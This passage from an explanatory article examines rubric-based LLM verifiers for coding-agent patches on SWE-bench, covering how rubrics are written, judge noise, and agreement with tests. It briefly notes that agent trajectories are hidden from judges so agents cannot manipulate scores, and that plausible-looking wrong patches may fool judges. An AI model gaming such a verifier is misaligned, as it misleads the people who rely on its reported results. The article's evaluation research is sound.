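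The chosen rule requires a reference patch, which an open issue doesn't have. In an experiment, the rule also gives the agent a slight hint about the size of the real fix, which the agent never sees. Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that other settings would need a rule that doesn't depend on the solution. One option is to let the agent decide, which gave the same AUC in their comparison. Its scores were less repeatable, but that result is based on 44 reference patches.

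Rubrics also vary when the instructions stay the same. Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks. The average number of criteria (10.42, 10.47 and 10.44) and the share of the weight on each axis barely changed, but the criteria themselves changed enough to move a patch's score by 0.11 on average. A patch that scores 0.8 on one rubric is therefore not clearly better than one that scores 0.7 on another, even if both rubrics are for the same task.

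### Searching for a better prompt

The strategy prompt came largely from an automated search. Gerek and colleagues wrote a first version by hand and improved it with GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a language model read what went wrong and propose revisions, and keeps the versions that score best. The search used 185 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with 809 patches whose test results were known.

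To compare prompts, the team needed a number for how well a prompt's rubrics agreed with the tests. Each patch contributed to it as follows:

- A patch that passed the tests contributed its rubric score.
- A patch that failed the tests contributed 1 if its rubric score was below 1, and 0 if it had a perfect score.

A prompt's fitness is the average over all the patches for a task, and then over all tasks. The best of 16 candidate prompts reached 0.897 on 37 tasks set aside for the purpose, compared with 0.838 for the handwritten prompt.

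Rubrics with a higher fitness do not necessarily rank patches better. Suppose that one passing patch scores 0.9 and two failing patches score 0.95 and 0.2. They contribute 0.9, 1 and 1 to the fitness, for an average of 0.97, even though a failing patch scored highest. A rubric that gave every patch 0.96 would have a fitness of at least 0.96 but be useless for ranking. Gerek and colleagues note that the measure does not reward any particular order among failing patches. They did not test how well rubrics from the handwritten prompt rank patches, so it is unknown whether the search improves ranking.

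The measure mostly penalizes rubrics for withholding points from patches that pass, which may be why so much of the final prompt is about not being too strict. It also inherits the tests' mistakes, so a rubric that gives a correct patch full marks earns 0 for it if a test wrongly rejects the patch. The resulting verifier scores patches without executing code, but like a trained classifier, it depends partly on earlier test runs.

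The search does not seem to have tailored the prompt to the tasks it used. SWE-bench Verified includes 85 of those tasks, and the final rubrics separated good patches from bad ones less well on these 85 than on the benchmark's other 415 tasks.

### Starting from the real fix

A different approach is to show the rubric writer the answer and have people correct the rubric. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this approach at Google, two months before *Agentic Rubrics* appeared. The bugs it covers were memory errors, data races and similar faults that automatic tools had found in Google's internal code.

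The team turned to rubrics because human reviewers disagreed. Three members each wrote their own requirements for five bugs and then judged 52 patches. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When two of them used the same rubric, agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.84, because much of the disagreement had been over what to require of a patch.

For each new bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from a template, using the bug report and the developer's fix. It did not explore the repository. The template has sections for the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer then edited the draft and recorded reasons for the changes, and a second checked them.

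Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit amounted to 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. They deleted material from 39 rubrics and added some to only three. The common problems were:

- unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal (31 rubrics)
- requirements that only a copy of the developer's fix would meet (10 rubrics)
- factual errors, such as a wrong account of the bug's cause (9 rubrics)

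Shi and colleagues then had Gemini judge 115 patches for 48 of the bugs, and compared its verdicts with those of human raters. All the patches had passed the test that reproduced the bug. With the unedited drafts, the judge's agreement with the raters (kappa) was 0.38, no better than the 0.39 it achieved when it saw the developer's fix and had no rubric. With the edited rubrics, kappa was 0.57. The gain came from the 44 patches that the raters considered valid, of which the judge accepted 29 with the drafts and 41 with the edited rubrics. It also accepted slightly more of the 71 invalid patches, 22 instead of about 19.

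These figures probably make the edited rubrics look better than they are, because the human raters used the same rubrics to reach their verdicts. If a mistaken requirement survived the editing, it could mislead both the raters and the judge, and their matching errors would count as agreement.

The benefit of showing the writer a solution is also uncertain. In the medical experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics lost nearly all their advantage when the writer had no reference answer. But medical answers and bug fixes differ in how many distinct versions can be correct, and a fifth of the Google drafts required something specific to the developer's fix. No one has yet compared rubrics written with and without access to the fix for the same repository tasks.

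Human editing is also untested on rubrics written by an agent that explores the repository. It would probably help most with overly strict criteria, since they are easy to delete. Missing requirements are harder to fix. Gerek and colleagues point out that reviewing a list of criteria cannot reveal what it leaves out, and that experts would first need to write down the requirements independently. The three additions at Google may therefore mean that the drafts were nearly complete, or that developers working from a draft seldom notice what is missing.

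## How a judge turns a rubric into a score

Once a rubric exists, the judge grades a patch in a single call, and a formula turns its verdicts into a score between 0 and 1.

### What the judge sees

The judge receives the issue text, the patch as a diff, and the criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues prompted it to return a single list that pairs every criterion with a 1 (met) or a 0 (unmet). Gerek and colleagues used the same prompt.

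The judge has no tools and cannot open the repository, so its only information about the surrounding code comes from the diff and the criteria. Neither team shows it the agent's trajectory. Raghavendra and colleagues withhold the trajectory to give agents fewer ways to manipulate the score, citing earlier work in which an agent's reasoning unduly swayed verifiers. Gerek and colleagues also hide the weights and axes to avoid biasing the verdicts. For example, a judge told that a criterion is a must-have might be less likely to fail a patch on it.

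The patch also has to fit in the judge's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Eight of the 7,299 patches in Gerek and colleagues' main experiment did not fit and received no score. Six included generated build files, and the other two contained a large installation script.

### The formula

Both teams compute the score in the same way:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

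Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

Here is an invented rubric for the calendar library that rejects 29 February, with the verdicts for two patches:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 29 February in leap years | 3 | met | met |
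| Still rejects 30 February | 3 | met | met |
| Rejects 29 February 1900, which was not a leap year | 2 | met | unmet |
| Leaves unrelated files unchanged | 1 | unmet | met |
| Adds a test with a leap-year date | 1 | unmet | met |

Patch A earns 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of the 10 points and Patch B earns 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, so both score 0.8.

### What a score of 0.8 means

According to Gerek and colleagues, a score of 0.8 means that the patch meets an estimated 80% of the rubric's requirements, by weight. They stress that it is not the probability of passing the tests. For example, patches A and B have equal scores. Patch A fixes the bug but changes an unrelated file and adds no test, while patch B accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. If one of the designated tests tries that date, patch A passes and patch B fails.

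A patch that changed nothing would score 0.6, so the score is not the percentage of the work completed. Such a patch would meet the criterion about unrelated files and the two about rejecting 30 February and 29 February 1900, because the unfixed library already rejects both dates.

Gerek and colleagues treat the rubric as a sample from a longer, unwritten list of everything a maintainer who knows the repository would require of a patch. The list includes only requirements that can be checked from the issue and the diff, so a high score offers no assurance against faults that can't be found without running the code. The rubric or the judge should catch mistakes visible in the diff, such as a call that still uses a function's old arguments after the patch changes them.

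### Two sources of error

A score can be wrong because of the criteria or the verdicts. The rubric agent may leave out a requirement or include something the task doesn't require. Gerek and colleagues call this item-sampling error. The judge may also be wrong about whether a patch meets a criterion, which they call rating error.

An error by either the rubric agent or the judge could give the faulty patch B full marks. If the rubric agent leaves out a criterion for the year 1900, the rubric has 8 points. Patch B earns all 8 and patch A earns 6, so the faulty patch wins by 1.0 to 0.75 even though the judge has made no mistake. If the rubric includes the criterion but the judge wrongly marks patch B as meeting it, patch B again scores 1.0. A better judge would prevent the wrong verdict but not the missing criterion.

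An experiment with human raters suggests that the choice of criteria matters a great deal. In the Google study described earlier, Shi and colleagues also had each rater judge the same patches again using another rater's rubric. Agreement between each rater's two sets of judgments was only 0.35 to 0.49 (kappa), lower than the agreement between two raters who shared a rubric. These figures are rough because the experiment used only five bugs.

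### Judging the same patch again

Repeating a judgment shows how much of the rating error is random. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B, and had GPT-5 judge each one five times. The verdict changed at least once for 2% of Sonnet 4.5's criteria and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. The team credits these low rates to its rules that each criterion must state one property and make sense by itself. Stronger models may follow those rules better.

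Gerek and colleagues ran a larger test on 100 tasks. For each task they took the reference patch and the agent patches with the lowest, median and highest scores. GPT-5.4 judged all 400 patches five times, using the same rubrics each time. Of the individual verdicts, 4.8% varied between runs. The standard deviation of a patch's score, a measure of how far it typically is from its average, was 0.020.

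That small average combines 275 patches whose scores never changed with 125 whose standard deviation must have averaged about 0.064. Scores move in jumps because rubrics are short. On a rubric with 21 points, one changed verdict on a must-have criterion moves the score by 3/21, or 0.14. Among the agents' patches, scores that were originally between 0.4 and 0.6 varied almost three times as much as those that were 0.8 or more. Scores are therefore less stable for partly successful patches, which a pass/fail test cannot tell apart.

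Repeated runs of one model also understate how much judges can disagree. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a set of coding tasks from Scale AI with criteria written by experts. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 30 answers to questions about code in five separate runs, and all five runs agreed on 99.2% of 510 criteria. The average kappa between runs was 0.98. When three different models judged the same work, kappa between pairs of them was only 0.74 to 0.84.

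### Writing the rubric again

Replacing the rubric changes scores much more than repeating the judgment. As described earlier, a patch's score moved by about 0.11 on average when Gerek and colleagues generated a new rubric for the same task. To compare the two sources of variation directly, they judged the 400 patches five times under each of three rubrics per task:

| What changes | Standard deviation of a patch's score | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) |
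|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's run | 0.020 | 0.96 |
| The rubric | 0.081 | 0.73–0.75 |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Any two of the three sets of rubrics ranked a task's four patches in exactly the same order for only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks, depending on the pair. This is poor agreement, because the team had chosen patches with low, middling and high scores and had averaged five judgments under each rubric to reduce the judge's noise. The three sets were about equally good at separating passing patches from failing ones overall, so the disagreement mainly affects conclusions about a single task.

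Scores are comparable only between patches judged against the same rubric, since one rubric may be stricter than another. The differences can be large. All 500 reference patches pass their designated tests, but on their own rubrics 59 received a perfect score and 47 scored below 0.5. A fixed pass mark, such as 0.7 for every task, would be much harder to reach on some tasks than on others, and Gerek and colleagues do not set one.

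A judge's scores can still be used to compare two agents if both attempt the same tasks and the judge applies the same rubrics. For a decision about one task, averaging the scores from several rubrics should reduce the effect of an unlucky choice of criteria. Each extra rubric would require another agent run, and averaging would not help if every rubric left out the same requirement.

### Stronger judges and longer reasoning

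A stronger judge seems to help only slightly. Raghavendra and colleagues used four judges with the same Sonnet 4.5 rubrics to choose among 16 patches per task from Qwen3-Coder. Best@16 was 52.6% with GPT-5-mini, and 54.2%, 54.3% and 55.0% with GPT-5 set to low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each figure has a margin of about 2.2 points either way, so the differences could be due to chance.

The choice of rubric writer made a bigger difference than the choice of judge, with about 11 points between the weakest and strongest writers described earlier. A team with a limited budget should probably spend it on the model that writes the rubric. However, this comparison covered only judges from the GPT-5 family, and a much weaker judge could do worse.

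Gerek and colleagues found that more reasoning made their judge less consistent. They ran GPT-5.4 without reasoning in their main experiment and then repeated the 400-patch test at medium effort:

| Reasoning effort | Verdicts that varied | Standard deviation of a patch's score | Tasks with the same ranking in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 0.020 | 63 of 100 |
| Medium | 6.9% | 0.030 | 57 of 100 |

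Medium reasoning effort also used about ten times as many output tokens and moved the average score of 107 patches by more than 0.10. Gerek and colleagues chose no reasoning because it gave more repeatable scores, but they did not check which setting gave more accurate verdicts. The reasoning judge may have detected, on some runs, real faults that the other judge always missed. Consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer a judge, since one that marked every criterion as met would be perfectly consistent.

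### One change, two scores

The task django-10914 shows how wrong a verdict can be. This is the issue about file permissions described earlier, and its reference patch replaces one line in a settings file:

`FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = None` becomes `FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = 0o644`

Twelve of the 14 agents that submitted a patch made the same effective change to the setting. Four of the 12 changed nothing else, and three of these scored 0.76 while the other scored 0.24.

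The whole difference comes from four criteria, which together carry 11 of the rubric's 21 points:

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Three patches | One patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| By default, both ways of saving an upload apply the new permission | 3 | met | unmet |
| A permission that the user has set is still applied | 3 | met | unmet |
| Both ways of saving end with the same permission | 3 | met | unmet |
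| Users can still turn the feature off | 2 | met | unmet |

The three patches earned 16 of 21 points and the other earned 5. The "unmet" verdicts are wrong, because the reference patch satisfies all four criteria with the same one-line change. Across all 12 patches, the judge marked all four criteria as met for five and all four as unmet for seven.

This is probably because the judge had to guess. The criteria concern the code that saves uploads, which does not appear in a diff that changes only the setting. A judge will mark all four criteria as met if it assumes this code reads the setting, and as unmet if it requires evidence. Because the criteria overlap, a single misreading can take 11 points off the score instead of 3. The rubric agent's instructions forbid both overlapping criteria and criteria that the judge can't check from the diff, but the agent wrote these anyway.

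Repeated judgments can reveal a verdict that wavers, but they can't show which answer is right. That requires correct answers to compare with.

### Checking verdicts against people

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases. Each case contains one piece of work by a model, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the work meets it. Of these cases, 843 concern coding and the rest concern research reports. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The team then rechecked each disagreement against the evidence to settle the final label.

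In the coding cases, the judge reads the agent's whole trajectory rather than only its patch. The trajectory averages 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many criteria concern the agent's conduct, such as whether it read a file before editing it. A patch is usually much shorter but contains less evidence.

Peng and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that the work meets and its accuracy on criteria that it doesn't. They need this measure because 698 of the 843 coding criteria are met. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. These are some of the coding results:

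| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human labellers, average of the two groups | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% |

The best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, close to the human average. One group of people scored 94.8% and the other 86.2%. GPT-5.4 did better than the second group even though the final labels came partly from that group's own work. Gerek and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as their judge, but Peng and colleagues ran it at its highest reasoning effort, so the 89.4% may not apply to a judge that does no reasoning.

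Even a good judge that is wrong about one criterion in ten will make one mistake, on average, when it scores a patch on a ten-criterion rubric. That mistake can change the patch's score by more than the difference between two patches' scores, and in training it becomes part of the reward.

Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly make two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the judge accepts partial evidence. In one case, the criterion required the agent to combine similar tests into single tests that run on several inputs. GPT-5.4 credited the agent for combining some of them but missed the repetitive ones that remained. At other times the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion, such as particular wording.

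The three best coding judges made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 20.6%. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. A panel of different models might therefore correct some of a single model's errors, but the team tested only repeated votes by the same model.

Some wrong verdicts may reflect cases that are hard for people too. With the edited rubrics at Google, the judge's agreement with the raters was 0.57 overall but 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the three raters had agreed from the start.

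### Ways to reduce judging errors

Peng and colleagues tried three changes with six of their judges, using a fifth of the benchmark. That subset has about 170 coding cases, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

**Scoring one criterion per call** made the largest difference. Every judge became less accurate when a call contained four or five coding criteria, and GLM-5.1 lost 23 points with four and 35 with five. This is a concern for repository rubrics because Raghavendra's and Gerek's judges both mark the entire rubric, often ten or more criteria, in one call. Their loss may be smaller, because grouping criteria never lowered a judge's accuracy by more than 6.5 points on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and most diffs are shorter than that. Neither team reports testing separate calls for whole rubrics, which would mean sending the issue and the diff again for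 each criterion.

Having each judge vote three times on a criterion and taking the majority improved all six judges on coding, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. More than five votes added little. If a judge is right about a criterion with probability p each time, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Voting therefore raises a probability of 0.8 to 0.90 but lowers one of 0.3 to 0.22. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria. Its overall accuracy rose by 0.6 points with three votes but was 3.6 points below its starting level with nine.

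**Stricter or looser instructions.** Telling judges to mark a criterion as met only if the evidence was explicit and complete raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy in judging coding work by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Telling them to accept equivalent wording or behavior lowered the accuracy of five of the six judges. A team would have to test such instructions on its own judge, against verdicts that people have checked.

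## Where rubric scores and test results agree and disagree

Errors in the criteria and in the verdicts both affect a patch's score. To check the scores, teams at Scale AI and Faros AI each compared them with the results of the designated tests in SWE-bench Verified. Patches that pass the tests usually score higher than patches that fail, but the scores separate the two groups much less clearly when the patches come from strong coding agents. When a score and a test result conflict, either one can be wrong.

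### Two comparisons with the tests

Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI scored patches from one small model, Qwen3-32B, which made 16 attempts at each task. Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI used public submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard from fifteen systems, made between June 2024 and December 2025. The systems resolved between 25.2% and 79.2% of the tasks they attempted.

| | Scale AI | Faros AI |
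|---|---|---|
| Patches | about 8,000 from one model | 7,291 from fifteen systems |
| Share that pass the tests | 22.6% | 50.5% |
| Rubric writer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | GPT-5.4, no reasoning |
| Pairs compared for the AUC | any passing patch with any failing patch | passing and failing patches for the same task |
| AUC | 0.886 | 0.826 |

In the Scale AI comparison, most passing patches scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches' scores varied widely and were often around 0.4 to 0.5. In the Faros AI comparison, passing patches averaged 0.836 and failing patches 0.513.

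Gerek and colleagues computed an AUC for each of 400 tasks and averaged the results. They could not compute one for the other 100 tasks because AUC requires both passing and failing patches, and the patches for each of those tasks either all passed or all failed. The average AUC was 0.826 (95% interval 0.805 to 0.847), but results varied widely between tasks. The rubric scored every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of the 400 tasks and did no better than chance on 9%.

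Some of this variation depends on which rubric the agent wrote. The team generated three sets of rubrics for 100 of the tasks, and the per-task AUCs correlated at only 0.58 to 0.74 between sets. A task with a low AUC might therefore get a higher one with a new rubric.

The AUC also differs between projects. It is 0.868 for Django, which supplies 188 of the 400 tasks, and averages about 0.79 across the other eleven projects. Among projects with more than one usable task, the web library Requests has the lowest AUC, at 0.578, but it had only eight usable tasks.

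### Why the two AUCs are not comparable

The Scale AI figure (0.886) and the Faros AI figure (0.826) measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The Scale AI figure is an AUC pooled across all tasks, and as described earlier, a verifier can raise a pooled AUC by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks.

Suppose three of four patches pass on an easy task, and one of four passes on a hard task. A verifier gives every patch for the easy task 0.9 and every patch for the hard task 0.3. These scores can't help choose among patches for either task, and the AUC within each task is 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a passing and a failing patch. The verifier orders nine correctly, ties on six and gets one wrong. With ties counting half, the pooled AUC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75.

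*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, expresses the relationship in a formula:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between tasks)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both patches belong to the same task. It is 6/16 in the example but usually very small in real data. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that pairs from different questions made up 99% of all pairs on average. One measure of a model's certainty had a pooled AUC of 0.799 but only 0.583 when comparing answers to the same question. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that used only how often agents failed each task had a pooled AUC of 0.945 but an AUC of exactly 0.5 within tasks.

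The Scale AI comparison also includes very few same-task pairs, at most 0.3% of those used to compute the 0.886. Each task has 16 patches, which form at most 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, so 500 tasks have at most 32,000 such pairs. Across all tasks, the roughly 1,800 passing and 6,200 failing patches form about 11 million pairs.

The Scale AI rubrics may still rank patches for the same task well. Pooling can also lower an AUC, because it compares scores from rubrics that differ in strictness. The patches differ too, and failures by a small model like Qwen3-32B may be cruder and easier to spot than those of the best leaderboard systems. Publishing both the pooled and the within-task AUC, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does for its own predictors, would show how much of the 0.886 comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

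### Which criteria separate good patches from bad

Gerek and colleagues also computed the AUC within tasks using the criteria on one axis at a time:

| Axis | AUC |
|---|---|
| File change | 0.773 |
| Spec alignment | 0.766 |
| Runtime | 0.760 |
| Integrity | 0.583 |
| All four together | 0.826 |

Integrity criteria predict test results only slightly better than guessing, because a patch can do no damage and still not fix the bug. Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen3-32B's failed patches, which lost points on the other three axes but did well on integrity.

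These criteria may still be useful, because the designated tests miss some of the damage that integrity criteria are meant to catch. Catching that damage doesn't raise a rubric's AUC when the AUC is based on those tests.

More surprisingly, file-change criteria, which are about where and how widely a patch edits the code, do as well as criteria about what the issue asks for. Most tasks in the benchmark need a small change to a single file, so editing the right place may be a large part of solving them. Location would probably be a weaker clue for a new feature that developers could build in several places.

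### Ranking systems by their failures

Tests give every failing patch the same verdict. If rubric scores contain more information, failing patches from stronger systems should score higher than those from weaker ones. Gerek and colleagues checked this by ranking the fifteen systems by the average rubric score of their failing patches. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 with the ranking by share of tasks resolved, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical.

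Different systems fail different tasks, which could distort the comparison. The correlation was still 0.950 when the team compared scores only within tasks, and 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports a correlation of 0.94 for six models in an earlier trial on SWE-bench Pro.

The results of individual tests provide some independent support for the rubric scores. Failing patches scored 0.474 on average if they passed none of the tests they were supposed to fix, 0.719 if they passed some, and 0.684 if they passed them all but broke something else. However, 2,999 of the 3,606 failing patches passed none. The systems' average scores on these patches also tracked their success rates closely, but the tests cannot show whether the better systems' patches came closer to working. Strong models may write tidier and more plausible code, which would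 raise their scores even if the patches were no nearer to a solution.

Rubric scores separate passing patches from failing ones less clearly as coding systems improve. Passing patches score about the same whichever system wrote them, with averages from 0.766 to 0.884, but failing patches from stronger systems score closer to that level. For the weakest system, a 7-billion-parameter model, passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones. For the strongest, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was only 0.062.

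The small gap has several possible explanations. Some of the strongest system's failures were near misses, with 29.8% of its failures passing at least some of the tests they were supposed to fix, compared with 3.8% for the weakest system. Other failures may be correct patches that a faulty test rejected, because a system that can solve most fair tasks will fail mainly on unfair ones. The judge may also be more easily misled by a strong model's mistakes. Fixed tests, too, can miss more of a strong model's mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the share of wrong solutions to short programming problems that passed the tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

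The AUC of 0.826 comes mostly from systems weaker than those in use today. A team that runs a single strong agent many times needs to tell that agent's good patches from its bad ones, and rubrics may be considerably worse at this. Gerek and colleagues do not report an AUC for strong systems alone.

### Failing patches with high scores

Gerek and colleagues call a score lenient if a failing patch gets at least 0.836, the average for passing patches. Of the failing patches, 645 (17.9%) got lenient scores. They call a score strict if a passing patch gets no more than 0.513, the average for failing patches. Of the passing patches, 289 (7.8%) got strict scores. Both labels describe the score relative to the test results, and someone has to examine the patch to find out whether the score or the tests were wrong.

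In django-16667, the tests were too narrow. The issue describes a crash in a form field for choosing dates when someone enters an enormous year. Django already had code that caught other invalid dates and returned the numbers the user had typed, joined by hyphens. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended this code to cover enormous years. The developer instead returned the fixed text "0-0-0", and the tests require that text even though the issue never mentions it. All fifteen systems failed the tests, but the nine patches that extended the existing code and changed no other file scored 1.0 on the rubric.

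These patches deserved the credit they got on the rubric, but the rubric was also too narrow. Two of its criteria, worth 5 of the 22 points, require a patch to return the numbers the user typed. The reference patch fails both and scores only 0.773. The issue doesn't specify the return value, and the test and the rubric require different ones. The agents scored well on the rubric because most of them chose the return value it requires.

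In astropy-8707, the tests were right. Astropy is a Python library for astronomy, and the issue asks two of its methods to accept raw bytes as well as text. A patch by a system called Gru added this, but it also edited two other files and left a stray piece of code in one of them:

`**kwargs):`

Python can't load a file that contains this line, so the tests stopped with an error before checking anything. The patch scored 0.943. The judge marked every integrity and runtime criterion as met, but those criteria concern only the two methods named in the issue. None requires the edited files to be valid Python.

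The error was visible in the diff, so catching it did not require running the tests. A syntax checker would have found it without the project's dependencies, and the same checker would work for every Python repository. Gerek and colleagues did not include one. Adding one would be an easy improvement, although it would not catch a missing import or a call to a function that doesn't exist.

To learn how common such cases are, Faros examined 152 patches that failed the tests but scored high on their rubrics. The patches came from about 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* gives the results. A language model classified each case using the patch, the official fix, the rubric and the test results. It also received the official fix's rubric score, because a low score would suggest a bad rubric.

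| Type of case | Share |
|---|---|
| Near miss: the right fix, but it fails on a detail | 47% |
| Valid solution with a different design from the official fix | 23% |
| Mechanical fault, such as a broken import or junk file | 12% |
| Incomplete work, such as placeholder code | 9% |
| Requested change works, but existing tests break | 7% |
| Faulty rubric | 1% |

Faros counts only the mechanical faults and incomplete work, about a fifth of the cases, as the judge's mistakes. The true share could be higher because Faros's description of a near miss also includes patches that fail because of a broken import, which makes the line between near misses and mechanical faults unclear. A patch that won't load may well be close to correct, and giving it partial credit is useful when comparing agents, but for someone choosing a patch to install, that patch is no better than any other failure. Faros also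 sells this kind of scoring, and no person checked each label.

The 23% with a different design suggest that disagreements between rubric scores and test results might reveal tasks with faulty tests. Faros tried to find such tasks this way and failed, because solutions with high rubric scores also fail sound tests.

### Passing patches with low scores

A low score for a passing patch can reveal a bug that the tests missed. Raghavendra and colleagues give the example of matplotlib-26291. Matplotlib, a charting library, crashed when a user put a small chart inside a larger one and saved the picture with its margins trimmed. The code that positions the small chart needs an object called a renderer to work out the chart's size, but it received none.

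Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash and passed the tests by returning a box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing. However, Matplotlib then ignored the small chart when trimming the margins, so the chart was no longer in the correct place in the saved picture. The rubric requires that the small chart keep its correct position and size, and that the fix work when the margins are trimmed. The tests didn't check either requirement, though any user would want both.

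Some of the same rubric's criteria are also too strict. Three require the patch to set the attribute `self.figure` before calculating the size. A patch that got a renderer another way would lose those points even if it drew the chart perfectly.

Strict criteria of this kind greatly affected the score in django-14122. The task was to stop Django from adding the fields of a model's default sort order to the GROUP BY clause, the part of a database query that determines how rows are grouped. Gru's patch stopped Django from adding any sort fields, including those a user had explicitly chosen. The patch passed the designated tests because they cover only the default order. The rubric has a criterion that explicit sorting must still affect the grouping, and the judge correctly marked it as unmet.

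The patch scored 0.083, while the reference patch scored 0.958. Most of that difference has nothing to do with the bug:

| Criteria that the patch failed | Points lost, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Explicit sorting still affects grouping | 3 |
| Uses the same mechanism as the reference patch (two criteria) | 6 |
| Behavior that the patch arguably did provide (three criteria) | 7 |
| Edits only the expected code and files (two criteria) | 5 |
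| Adds a test | 1 |

The patch would have scored 9/24, or 0.375, if it had received credit for the behavior it did provide. The rubric revealed a real fault that the tests had missed, but the actual score makes the patch look much worse than it is. The list of unmet criteria is much more informative than the score alone.

### How often the complaints are useful

Raghavendra and colleagues tried to measure how many unmet criteria point to real problems. On 100 tasks, they treated a score of 0.7 or more as acceptance. GPT-5 then used the issue, the reference patch and the tests to label individual criteria as useful or not.

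When the rubric and the tests agreed about a patch, GPT-5 labelled 78% of the criteria as useful. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, it labelled 54% of the unmet criteria as useful. The most common complaints in this group were that the patch missed the root cause (17.5%) or failed to handle unusual cases (15.1%). The other 46% of the unmet criteria were not useful, for example because they required one particular fix or repeated another criterion.

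Writing for a wider audience, Raghavendra and colleagues say that rubrics are "often right" when they disagree with the tests, and describe the 54% as a share of these disagreements. In the original study, it is a share of unmet criteria. A patch might fail four criteria, two of them justifiably, and still be correct, because GPT-5 could also label a complaint about unrelated edits as useful. If 46% of the complaints are mistaken, dropping them would probably raise some of these patches' scores above 0.7.

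The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 both judged the patches and labelled the criteria, so it could have misread a patch the same way both times. Seeing the reference patch may also have made it more likely to label a criterion as reasonable if it matched the developer's approach. No human has checked these labels. The closest human evidence is the Google study by Shi and colleagues, in which developers removed unnecessary requirements from most of the draft rubrics, though the model that wrote those drafts had seen the fix.

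Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which means many low scores could be justified. However, nobody has checked how many of the 289 low-scoring patches in the Faros AI comparison are wrong.

### Criteria that fit only one solution

Reference patches can also help reveal excessive demands in a rubric, because the project accepted each patch as a fix. In the Faros AI comparison, their average score was 0.814 and their median was 0.880. Their average was lowest on file change (0.750) and highest on integrity (0.883).

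The developer's patch can lose a point even when the criterion is sound. The patch may lack something desirable, such as a test, or the judge may have made a mistake, as it did with the upload permissions in django-10914. But criteria that specify too precisely where an edit must go would lead to low file-change scores like these, and Raghavendra and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their rubrics.

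Gerek and colleagues gave their agent lengthy instructions to accept any correct solution, yet their reference patches scored no higher on average than Scale AI's, which averaged 0.82. This suggests that the instructions did not solve the problem of correct solutions losing points, but it does not show that they failed, because the two teams used different models to write the rubrics and judge the patches.

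A further test by Gerek and colleagues looks at agents' patches directly. They measured how closely each passing patch resembled the reference patch:

1. Take the lines that each patch adds to the source code, leaving out tests.
2. Replace most names, numbers and pieces of text with placeholders, so that renaming a variable makes no difference.
3. Split the result into overlapping sequences of three symbols.
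4. Calculate the share of the reference patch's sequences that also occur in the agent's patch.

They counted a patch as written differently if this share was below one half, and 38% of the passing patches met that condition. They then compared each group of passing patches with the failing patches for the same tasks.

| Passing patches | Average score | AUC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the reference patch | 0.872 | 0.872 |
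| Written differently | 0.777 | 0.763 |

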